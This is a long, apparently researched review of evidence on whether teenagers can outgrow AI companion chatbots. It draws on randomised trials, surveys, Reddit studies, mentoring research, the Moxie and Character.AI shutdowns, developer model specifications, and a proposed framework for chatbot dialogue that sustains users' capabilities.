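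The researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made them lonelier. A woman whose boyfriend has just left may talk to ChatGPT for hours and feel lonelier that month, but she might have felt just as lonely without it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month with ChatGPT was better or worse than a month without it.

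In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested something closer to companionship. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed interest in the user, and described feelings and experiences as if they had them. The researchers adjusted the warmth in small steps using a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity.

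Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of a chatbot and asked them to chat with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some people discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed British politics. Some had a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
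| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | 2.7 points higher |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Mood just after a conversation | 2.5 points higher |
| Depression, anxiety and wellbeing after a month | No detectable difference |
| Loneliness and social connection after a month | No detectable difference |

People also got used to the warmth. In the first conversation they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Their sadness when conversations ended still rose over the month, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", as when someone keeps opening a social media app she no longer enjoys. Most of the rise came in the last week, though, when people were about to lose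 daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness that something was ending.

About 45% of people came to like the AI more and want it more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. The remaining third did not come to want it more, and some of them lost interest altogether. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the AI more but like it less. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was about one in 11. The researchers sorted people by trends in a month of ratings, so some probably landed in a group by chance. Wanting something more while liking it less is also much milder than dependence, since people were counted whether or not they had lost sleep or friends.

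People who discussed their feelings also relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 points in the fourth. Topic made a larger difference than warmth, which suggests that a company couldn't prevent reliance just by making its companion sound more like a machine. After a month, the people who had discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once, so the conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm.

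Whether the AI remembered earlier conversations mostly made no difference to how much people liked it or how they felt after a month. This is slight evidence against the idea that memory makes a companion harder to outgrow, although four weeks of small talk and politics builds little shared history.

Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off. According to Kirk and colleagues, typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

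This trial is the best evidence that a companion's design can make people want more of it. The effects were small, though, and came from adults who talked to an assigned chatbot for a few minutes a day. A teenager who picks her own character and talks to it until midnight may react more strongly, or she may get bored sooner.

People also want to carry on with activities other than using companions. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that when the researchers checked four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. Few parents would worry if their daughter kept up a daily crossword, but if she kept using a companion, they would want to know what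 she was getting from it and what she had stopped doing.

### Relief that lasts an evening

Companions can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes four studies, including one in which talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much the companion would help. In another of the studies, which lasted a week, participants consistently felt less lonely just after using the companion.

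This relief is a real benefit, and it may be the one that matters most to a boy who has had a miserable day at school. But feeling better each evening doesn't show that he will need the companion less over time.

Contact with people may work better than a companion over a longer period. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness over time more than chatting with a highly supportive chatbot did. This supports the view that a companion should steer a lonely teenager towards others. However, the researchers supplied the person to text. A teenager who has nobody to text lacks that option, and her parents would rightly object if she went looking for a stranger.

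In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found the strongest evidence for therapy chatbots, which reduced symptoms over short periods in some settings. They say the evidence that companions reduce loneliness in the long term is still emerging.

The Reporter for Kids, a Taiwanese news site for children, describes a study of more than 10,000 teenagers who used a conversational app designed by clinical psychologists, coaches and engineers. Using the app was associated with higher wellbeing over four months. The app was less human-like than today's companions, and the teenagers who kept using it may have been the ones who were already improving. The study is still encouraging because it suggests that teenagers will use a product that isn't presented as a friend.

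### Whether the loneliness or the chatbot comes first

Outside experiments, people choose whether to use a companion, and lonely people seem especially likely to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 90% of students who used a companion were lonely, compared with 53% in similar groups of students. This difference doesn't by itself show that companions made the students lonely, because many may have been lonely before they started, just as people in a doctor's waiting room were often ill before they arrived.

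Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or the use of AI for companionship changes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

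The result depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of chatbots for company tended to become lonelier afterwards. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

The two results could both be true. Someone who feels cut off might turn to a chatbot, and the chatbot might then make them feel a little more alone without changing how many friends they have. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns instead of testing a prediction made in advance. Repeated surveys also can't rule out a third cause, such as a move to a new city.

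*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI. As critics of companions would expect, people who kept up their companionship with AI tended to have lower wellbeing later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second, about a year later. Users who had lost interest in the app may also have lost interest in the survey, and their answers are the ones needed to show whether users outgrow companions.

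*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a study of students in China, found that feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness at the next survey. It also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. If this is right, a companion could comfort a shy student now but make her more anxious around people later, so that she needs it more. The findings are tentative, because the study was short and relied on students' own reports. A stricter analysis that would have helped separate changes within each student from differences between students did not produce a usable result.

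Researchers also disagree about whether lonely people benefit most from companions or are harmed most by them. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the lonely. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who used companions for emotional support. The two groups may have used companions differently. A widower who chats about baseball and a student who confides only in a chatbot are both lonely, but there is little reason to expect companions to affect them in the same way.

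### What children chose

The best experiment with children tested first impressions of a chatbot. For *I am here for you*, Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang preregistered their study and recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates.

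In the "relational" conversation, the chatbot told the student that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the "transparent" one, it was kind but more matter-of-fact, and pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings. In both, it encouraged the student to speak to the group.

| Preferred style | Children | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
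| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These figures leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 31 of the children. Parents were more likely than children to prefer the transparent style, but most still chose the relational one, so parents may not insist on less human-like companions.

The children found the relational chatbot more human-like and trustworthy and felt much closer to it emotionally, but they did not find it significantly more helpful. Kirk and colleagues got a similar result with adults, who rated warm and cold versions as equally helpful. A company could therefore make a companion less intimate without children thinking its advice had got worse, although many of them would like it less.

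Children who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than children who preferred the transparent style. They also reported more stress and anxiety. Their friendships were worse than those of children who liked both styles equally. The groups did not differ significantly in depression.

The children who preferred the relational style were "vulnerable" only in comparison with those who preferred the transparent style. They scored about 51 on the anxiety scale, where 50 is average, while the other group scored about 45. Only about 35 children chose the transparent style, so the comparison rests on a small group.

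The experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot's style changes how children see it, because the same children judged both styles. It can't show that the relational style makes children rely on a chatbot more, because none of them chatted with either chatbot. The transparent chatbot also talked about itself in a stilted way, referring to what "AI" knows, and some children may have disliked that more than its honesty. If children are like the adults in Kirk's trial, warmth appeals to them most at first impression.

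Still, the result is a problem for companies that want to build a companion children can outgrow, because the style most children prefer at first sight also makes them feel closest to the chatbot.

Surveys of teenagers are consistent with this pattern but don't explain it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, surveyed 1,589 Chinese pupils, who were 14 or 15 on average. Those who reported more emotional abuse or neglect at home were more emotionally reliant on AI, as were those with more anxiety. The links were weak, with abuse and neglect accounting for about 5% of the differences in reliance. The survey did not measure how often pupils used AI or whether their reliance harmed them.

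It seems more likely that unhappy homes lead children to AI than that AI makes homes unhappy, but a single survey can't show which causes which. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the same point about research on chatbot dependence in general. It adds that comparing long-term users with newer ones doesn't solve the problem, because the long-term group includes only people who didn't give up their companion.

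PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes students who were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they were lonely or in a bad mood. Whether they thought of the chatbot as a friend made no significant difference. These students seem to have used the chatbot to cope, and a way of coping is easier to give up when things improve than a friend is.

### Teenagers who tried to stop

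Teenagers' own accounts give more detail on how reliance grows and ends. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, searched a Reddit forum about Character.AI for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", and collected 318 posts by people who said they were 13 to 17.

Many of the teenagers had started using companions for creative play, or because they were struggling and had nobody supportive to talk to. Some then described signs that psychologists associate with behavioural addiction. They needed to use the companion more than before, felt bad without it, and went back after deciding to stop. They wrote about losing sleep, falling behind at school and drifting away from people. These accounts show that some teenagers do become dependent in the full sense.

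Teenagers described three main reasons for stopping their use of a companion app. Some realised the app was harming them. Some became more involved in life offline, for instance through relationships with people. Others stopped because the company had changed or restricted the app.

Becoming more involved offline is the only reason for quitting a companion that looks much like outgrowing it. A girl who makes friends in the school orchestra and forgets to open the app probably does need it less. A boy who deletes it because his marks are falling may still want it every night, which would explain why some teenagers who quit went back. A teenager who stops because the company has ruined her favourite character has only lost access to it, which can itself be distressing.

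These posts can't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for words that people use when they have a problem, so they would have missed a teenager who enjoyed the app for a summer and got bored. The posts also can't show how things turned out for the writers, because more than nine in ten posted only once.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a larger study by some of the same researchers, found more evidence of benefits. It used a language model to pick out posts that were probably by teenagers from 260 Reddit communities, and analysed quotations from 3,930 of those posts. Some users had received help from a companion that they could use in ordinary life. One had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot before finding the confidence to tell a boy that they liked him. Another had used a companion to work out what they did and didn't want from a relationship.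 A third had tried out different pronouns with a companion first because it felt less awkward than trying them with a person.

Others described the reverse. One user said the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations. Another used a companion almost every day and gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

In all, 1,553 posts mentioned companions as an always-available source of support, and 1,730 mentioned harms such as guilt, trouble at school or loss of control. The two totals can't be fairly compared, because the same post could count towards both and the researchers had told the model to prioritise passages about dependence and distress. Still, the numbers make it hard to believe that companions only help teenagers or only harm them.

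Quitting one AI companion may not end a person's need for one. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, 110 people who already had a companion chatted once a week with a plain chatbot researchers had built. By the third week, they were coming to see it much as they saw their own companion. People appear to carry much of the relationship from one chatbot to another. If teenagers do the same, one who leaves Character.AI could feel comfortable with another chatbot within a month.

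### Whether anyone has watched the need fall

None of these studies followed minors long enough to see whether they came to need a companion less. The study of 10,000 teenagers lasted four months and measured wellbeing, which could rise because an app was helping or because the teenagers no longer needed it. Kim, Xie and Yang met each child once. The Reddit studies include teenagers who say they have stopped using companions, but do not cover what happened to them a year later.

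This gap affects both sides. People who expect teenagers to outgrow companions can point to some who did, but can't say how many. People who think companions make themselves more necessary can cite Kirk's trial, but it showed only a modest effect on adults over four weeks. Such an effect may not last in teenagers, who lose interest in many things within a school term.

Longer studies are under way. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes one that will follow 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months, using data from their phones as well as their own reports. It was still recruiting in June 2026. Over 18 months, some teenagers may change schools or lose and make close friends, so the researchers could see whether their use of AI changes with these events. But the study covers digital interactions of all kinds, and because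 everyone in it will have a boyfriend or girlfriend at the start, it will include few of the teenagers who worry people most, those with nobody to talk to.

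## What happens when a companion or mentor is withdrawn

A companion that steps back could hurt a teenager, especially if she takes its absence as rejection. Volunteer mentors are the closest human comparison, because they also come from outside the family and may leave within months.

### Mentors who stopped coming

Big Brothers Big Sisters is a US charity that pairs children with adult volunteers. *The Test of Time* (Grossman and Rhodes, 2002) used a trial that randomly assigned 1,138 applicants aged 10 to 16 either to be eligible for a mentor immediately or to join a waiting list. Of those eligible immediately, 378 were matched with a mentor and completed the final interview. Most pairs met at least three times a month, usually for several hours.

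After 18 months, Grossman and Rhodes compared the mentored children with similar children who had no mentor, on ten outcomes.

| How long the match lasted | Share of matches | Clear differences from children without a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 6% | Lower self-worth and less confidence in schoolwork |
| 3 to 6 months | 13% | Better relationship with parents, less hitting |
| 6 to 12 months | 36% | Less truancy and drug use |
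| A year or more | 45% | Better on seven outcomes, including self-worth, relationship with parents, and drug and alcohol use |

The trial randomised who was offered a mentor, but not how long the mentor stayed. A boy who often quarrels may lose his mentor quickly and also do worse at school, without one causing the other. To get around this, Grossman and Rhodes used events that made a child ineligible for the programme, such as moving away or a parent remarrying. These events can end a match even if the pair get on well.

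The longest matches still appeared to have the best outcomes, and the study is better evidence that lasting relationships help than that short ones do harm. For matches of under six months, the only clear change was an increase in drinking. But the method could barely predict which matches would be that short, so the results don't show whether early endings do harm. The table's first row also covers only about 23 children.

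In any given month, mentoring matches with 13- to 16-year-olds were 65% more likely to end than matches with younger children. Children referred to the charity for being "overly dependent on adults" were almost twice as likely as others to lose their mentor, perhaps because mentors found them demanding. These are also the kind of children an AI companion might try hardest to make more independent.

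A new mentor doesn't necessarily make up for the loss of the old one. *The Test of Time in School-Based Mentoring*, which used a later trial of 1,139 pupils, found that pupils who still had their mentor at the end of the year had improved academically. Pupils whose matches ended early did no better or worse than pupils without a mentor, but those who then got a replacement did worse. Pupils who needed a replacement may have differed from the rest, so this doesn't prove that the second mentor did harm, but it is a reason not to assume that a teenager who loses one companion will be fine once she finds another.

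Mentors often leave because they feel overwhelmed, burned out or unappreciated. Researchers have therefore learned a good deal about mentoring relationships that fail, but very little about those that end because the child no longer needs them.

### Four kinds of ending

A relationship with a companion can end suddenly or on a date announced in advance. It can also end because the user decides to stop or has become more capable. These endings can overlap, as when a girl deletes an app because she now has friends to talk to.

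| Ending | Example | What researchers have studied |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A company switches off a robot's servers | Mentors who left early, public reactions to closures, and one small experiment |
| Scheduled | A companion stops on a date users know beforehand | The same experiment, which gave some people a warning |
| Chosen by the user | A boy deletes the app | Reddit posts, mostly by people of unknown age |
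| Following growth in ability | A companion stops helping with quarrels once a girl handles them well | Nothing on companions, and one small study of a reading robot |

The proposal depends on the last kind, which is the least studied.

### Moxie

In 2020, the company Embodied released Moxie, a $799 robot that used an AI model to chat with children about their lives. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, the robot focused on social and emotional skills rather than being an all-purpose friend. Embodied designed it to track each child's progress on an established scale of everyday skills, report to parents and use the results to choose activities.

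Moxie was therefore closer than most products to a companion that could detect when it had done its job. But its company closed in 2024 for reasons unrelated to any child's progress. heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that a prospective backer had pulled out at short notice. Moxie needed the company's servers, so families learned that it would stop working within days. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of confused, crying children saying goodbye to it.

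Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed Embodied's public statements and what users wrote online. They found that the company had no structured way of preparing families for their last conversations with its robot, which left parents to handle the technical problems, explanations and children's feelings. They recommend that makers of social robots plan the end of a product as carefully as its introduction.

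The videos show that the closure upset children at the time, but not how they felt a month later. Their distress may have passed quickly. The loss could also have affected their learning. Longreads (2026), summarising a feature in MIT Technology Review, notes research suggesting that companion robots can help autistic and other neurodivergent children practise social skills. A child who was making progress with Moxie lost that practice whether or not she was ready to stop.

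### Four weeks' notice at Character.AI

Character.AI gave its young users more warning. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day at first and gradually lower the limit, Fortune (2025) reported. The company promised teenagers other activities, such as making videos and stories with characters.

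The company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the change would affect about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

The falling daily limit only rationed time, although it resembled fading. It applied to every minor on the same schedule, whether they had found other people to talk to or had just lost their closest friend. Parents who stop accommodating a child's fears, by contrast, stay with the child and keep offering comfort.

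Some teenagers welcomed the ban, including one who had tried and failed to quit, but others were distraught. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, consider the ban a "much-needed intervention" but report that several users called it "absolute hell". According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Reddit users who were probably teenagers wanted time to adjust to age restrictions and something to use instead. One had already left a platform that asked for a face scan to check their age, because they feared being hacked or identified.

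Nobody seems to have published a study that followed these teenagers after the ban, so it isn't known how many turned to friends, found another chatbot or felt worse for a while. According to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, the company's chief executive said that earlier restrictions had sent some under-18s to less safe platforms. He had an interest in saying so, because it makes his competitors look worse, but the claim is plausible. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) write in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* that data on what happens when children form relationships with AI are scarce.

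Some teenagers may not have lost access. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) points out that it is easy to sign up to Character.AI with a false age. Any study of the ban would have to find out who had stopped using the app, and a 15-year-old who still uses it has a good reason not to say so.

Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, so its adult users may now lose their companions too. Old conversations could also outlast the relationships. Minors could still read their past chats after the ban, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a blog post from November 2026, says that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users'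 chat histories, provided the records can be transferred without asking users for consent again. A girl who stopped using her companion at 15 might reasonably have expected their conversations to stay private.

### Whether a warning helps

Character.AI's notice didn't prevent distress, but it may have reduced it. *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 people who interacted with an AI companion. The companion ended without warning for some of them, while others knew in advance.

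People who had a warning felt less loss, and the largest difference was in sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's sense of loss, after a statistical adjustment. It most helped those who had responded to the companion most as they would to a person. The researchers also found no short-term commercial cost to giving a warning.

With only 26 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the comparison between more and less attached people is even less reliable. Losing a companion in an experiment is also much less serious than losing one that a teenager has confided in for a year. But a warning is easy to give, and there is no good reason to wait for a larger study first.

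The right length of warning is harder to determine. A month's notice gives a teenager time to find someone else to talk to, but she may get sadder as the date approaches, as adults did in the last week of the trial of warm and cold chatbots.

An ending may be easier if everyone expects it from the start. Grossman and Rhodes suggest that some mentoring programmes, such as those that follow the school calendar, may do less harm when they finish because pupils begin with different expectations. That would support giving AI companions a fixed end date. But they offer this as a possibility for others to study, and their own data came from a programme without fixed end dates.

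### Endings that users chose

Poonsiriwong and her co-authors studied why people react so differently when a companion changes or disappears. They collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums, including those for Character.AI and Replika. Removing deleted and empty posts left 307,717. They used a language model to pick out 86,551 that seemed to be about an ending or a disruptive change. They then read about 800 posts closely, in batches, and stopped when two consecutive batches added nothing new.

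Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company that ran it. When an update changed its personality, they believed the real companion was still there, trapped behind the new safety rules. People who thought they could reverse the loss often kept trying to, for instance by loading old conversations into another service. One user knew each copy would fail but felt unable to stop what they called a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

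The way Character.AI cut off minors may be a problem, because a boy who can still read his old chats, and who could get the character back by lying about his age, has reason to think the relationship hasn't really ended.

Endings that users chose were less common in the posts but seemed to bring more closure. People who had decided to stop asked for less help and more often wrote about the relationship as something in the past. One had made rules not to go back, send a last message or look for a replacement character. Another said their companion had helped them realise they were transgender and come out to people they knew. This user now wanted to live offline instead of "hiding in a digital space".

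Stopping can hurt even when the user chooses it. The paper opens with a married man who deleted a role-playing app because it was taking up too much of his time and thoughts, then felt empty and broken. The researchers' summary of common reactions also includes repeatedly trying to fix things, or getting stuck, after endings that users had chosen. These reactions are in some tension with the researchers' claim about closure.

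Another, simpler explanation for the closure is that people may choose to leave when they are already nearly ready. If so, letting everyone choose would not make everyone ready. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied single posts and could not follow people over time. They also found very little discussion of safety measures aimed at minors, so their results can't show whether 14-year-olds would benefit from making the decision themselves. Some of the teenagers who quit Character.AI by choice later went back.

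### A companion with a built-in life cycle

Poonsiriwong and colleagues turned their findings into four design principles:

- Endings should be clear, and users should be able to start them.
- A companion should make room for grief but also help people turn to what comes next.
- Role-play should be practice for conversations with people, with clear signs that the character is fictional.
- The companion should lead users towards human relationships instead of taking their place.

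They illustrated these with screens for a companion that looks like a cloud. Clouds form and disperse, so the user would know from the start that this one would not last. If she said she was nervous about approaching someone at lunch, it would offer to rehearse the conversation in a labelled role-play mode with a visible exit button. Afterwards it would ask what she had learned and how she might use it. Other screens would encourage her to get back in touch with a friend and let her write the message immediately.

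Once she had made enough progress to contact a friend despite her anxiety, the app would invite her to think about finishing. In another version, the cloud would suggest finishing and tell her that the skills she had practised "leave with you, not with me". She could then join other users in a farewell ritual and look back at achievements such as the conversations she had started.

This is the most detailed description so far of a companion that ends because its user has grown. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues have not tested any of it on users, and they say future work should look for unintended consequences.

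One such consequence might arise if the cloud suggests the ending, because its user may feel that it is leaving her. The evidence of closure concerns people who chose to stop, whereas some people in the Reddit posts reacted intensely when they believed that their companion had broken up with them. A girl could also take it much more personally if a companion said goodbye because it had judged her ready than if a ban applied to all minors.

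The design could also give young people a reason to hide their progress. If a lonely boy learns that he will lose his companion when he makes a friend, he may stop mentioning the friend or put off making one. He would have less to lose if the companion only stopped helping him with introductions and otherwise stayed available.

The researchers acknowledge that some users have no human relationships to move on to, perhaps because the people around them would not accept who they are. They don't want to take away what may be someone's only support. Their advice is therefore useful even for a companion that is never meant to end. They recommend that companies assess how a major update will affect users before releasing it, introduce changes gradually and let people keep a readable copy of their conversations.

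### Outgrowing a reading robot

Children have outgrown at least one talking robot and did not have to give it up. In 2021, twenty families with a child aged 3 to 6 took home Luka, a robot that helps young children with reading. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) went back to 19 of those families four years later, when the children were 7 to 10 and no longer needed Luka's lessons.

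Eighteen of the nineteen families still had the robot. Use had dropped sharply after the first year and then stayed low. About half the families sometimes used it for stories or entertainment, and some older children had passed it on to younger siblings. One girl kept it on a shelf with her storybooks and special toys, and said "I like knowing they're there". The other family had given theirs to a cousin's child.

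These children needed the robot less because they had learned to read, and nobody made them say goodbye. This resembles how children outgrow comfort blankets, and it suggests that a companion can become less important to a child without a formal ending. However, a reading robot has a specific purpose that ends once the child can read, unlike a companion that can talk about anything. The families had also volunteered for a study, so they may have been fonder of the robot than most families would be.

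Outgrowing the lessons didn't protect every child from a sudden loss. In one family the robot's battery ran down, and a nine-year-old boy burst into tears and cried "He's dead! We killed him!" He calmed down when his parents plugged it in and it started again. Parents could not restart a companion if the company had switched off its servers, so a companion that children are meant to outgrow may still need to work long after they have stopped using it much.

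## How the goal could be written into a companion's behaviour

A developer who wants to build a companion that young people can outgrow has to turn that aim into instructions or training targets for the model. Large AI companies already publish instructions for their models, and some of these cover emotional reliance.

### What developers already ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". This is close to the idea of a companion that builds ability, but it doesn't specify how much anyone should rely on ChatGPT, since a girl could understand her choices better every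 month and still consult ChatGPT about all of them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, including a commitment to encourage "offline relationships and trusted resources". OpenAI updated them for the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a young user, claim to be conscious or encourage emotional dependence. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that her team had looked for cues that "might make a teenager kind of develop a relationship to it".

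Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. That is closer to dependence than to reliance in general. This definition would not cover a boy who tells ChatGPT about every quarrel but sleeps, studies and sees his friends as usual. OpenAI has tested its models for emotional reliance since 2025, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes. The test checks whether ChatGPT's replies might reinforce unhealthy dependence, so it can't show whether any user came to rely on ChatGPT less.

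Anthropic publishes a similar document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which it sums up its aim as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". In a separate post, Anthropic says it did not design Claude for emotional support and wants to avoid AIs exploiting people's emotions to increase engagement or revenue.

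None of these passages contains an instruction for a model to reduce anyone's reliance. OpenAI wants reliance to stay healthy and leave room for other people, and Anthropic doesn't want companies to exploit it. The head of the American Psychological Association came closer when he mentioned young people's "development of independent thinking and skills" in a comment that OpenAI published with its teen principles. But he recommended that trusted adults supervise and discuss young people's use of AI, and did not suggest that the AI reduce its own role.

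Models don't always follow written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person. ChatGPT for Teens has a Study mode that gives hints and step-by-step guidance, but teenagers can skip these by choosing "Show me the answer".

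### Support that keeps the user capable

*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed attempt to set users' abilities as the goal. It proposes a framework called capability-sustaining emotional dialogue for chatbots that people return to for emotional support over weeks or months. The framework isn't specifically about minors, and nobody has tested it with users.

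Wang and colleagues argue that most research on supportive chatbots has a narrower goal. They used AI models to classify 91 papers by title and abstract. Of the 60 that built or evaluated a system, 57 aimed mainly to relieve distress. None of the 91 appeared to measure whether users became more capable, but abstracts sometimes leave out things that the full papers report, so the classification may have missed some that did.

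The framework covers four capacities:

- **Emotion regulation:** calming down or facing a feeling in a way that suits the situation.
- **Active coping:** doing something about the cause of the stress.
- **Self-endorsed decisions:** making choices that are one's own, with or without advice.
- **Social connectedness:** feeling close to people and that one belongs.

"Sustaining" these capacities can mean strengthening them, keeping them at an adequate level or preventing the chatbot from eroding them. An adult who already handles quarrels well may only need to keep doing so. A 14-year-old is still learning, so a companion that kept her from improving would hold her back even if her skills got no worse.

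Wang and colleagues treat a person's passing emotion and her lasting capacities as separate things that can move in opposite directions. They write this as:

s(k+1) = Φ(s(k), d(k), ε(k))

Here s(k) is the user's state at session k, made up of her emotion and her four capacities. The conversation in that session is d(k), and ε(k) is stress from the rest of her life. Φ is the unknown process that turns these into her state at the next session, s(k+1).

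Wang and colleagues describe a "comfort trap", in which conversations make the user feel better but weaken her capacities. A girl might feel better each time her companion tells her what to say to a friend, but gradually become less able to think of it herself. Wang and colleagues cite Kirk's trial of warm and cold chatbots, in which people became more attached without any gain in wellbeing. But the trial found no detectable loss of social connection, so it is at most partial evidence for the trap.

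To detect the trap, researchers would have to look beyond single conversations. Wang and colleagues suggest four timescales:

| Timescale | What to assess | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Whether one reply is understanding, well grounded and free of flattery, keeps to proper limits and respects the user's choices | The companion takes a girl's hurt seriously without declaring her friend to be in the wrong |
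| Conversation | Whether the user ends it more able to act than when she began | She starts out wanting to block her friend and ends with a plan to talk to her |
| Longitudinal | Her capacities over many sessions, and whether she copes better than expected given the stress she is under | By summer, a quarrel no longer ruins her week |
| Termination | Her distress when the companion changes or closes, any repeated attempts to get it back, and whether she finds support elsewhere | The app shuts down and she takes the next quarrel to her aunt |

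Good scores on individual replies and whole conversations don't guarantee good results over longer timescales. Wang and colleagues prove this by imagining two companions that produce identical conversations and identical changes during them, but after each session one user's capacities grow and the other's shrink. A company that assessed only replies and conversations could not tell the two companions apart.

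### Benefit within three limits

Wang and colleagues then combine the timescales into one problem, which is to find the way of replying that does the most good without breaking three limits:

maximise J(π) = Σ w(ℓ) J(ℓ, π)

subject to Dep ≤ δ, Aut ≥ α0 and Soc ≥ σ0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The companion's policy, meaning how it chooses its replies |
| J(π) | The total benefit of that policy |
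| ℓ | One of the four timescales |
| J(ℓ, π) | The benefit of the policy on that timescale |
| w(ℓ) | How much that timescale counts |
| Σ | Add up the results for all four timescales |
| Dep | The share of emotional episodes that the user takes to the companion, averaged over sessions |
| δ | The highest acceptable value of Dep |
| Aut | The share of decisions involving the user's values in which she stays in control |
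| α0 | The lowest acceptable value of Aut |
| Soc | The change in how connected the user feels to other people between the first session and the last |
| σ0 | The lowest acceptable value of Soc |

Suppose a girl gets upset ten times in a month. If she takes four of these episodes to the companion and three to friends, and handles three by herself, Dep is 0.4. Counting such episodes in real life is much harder.

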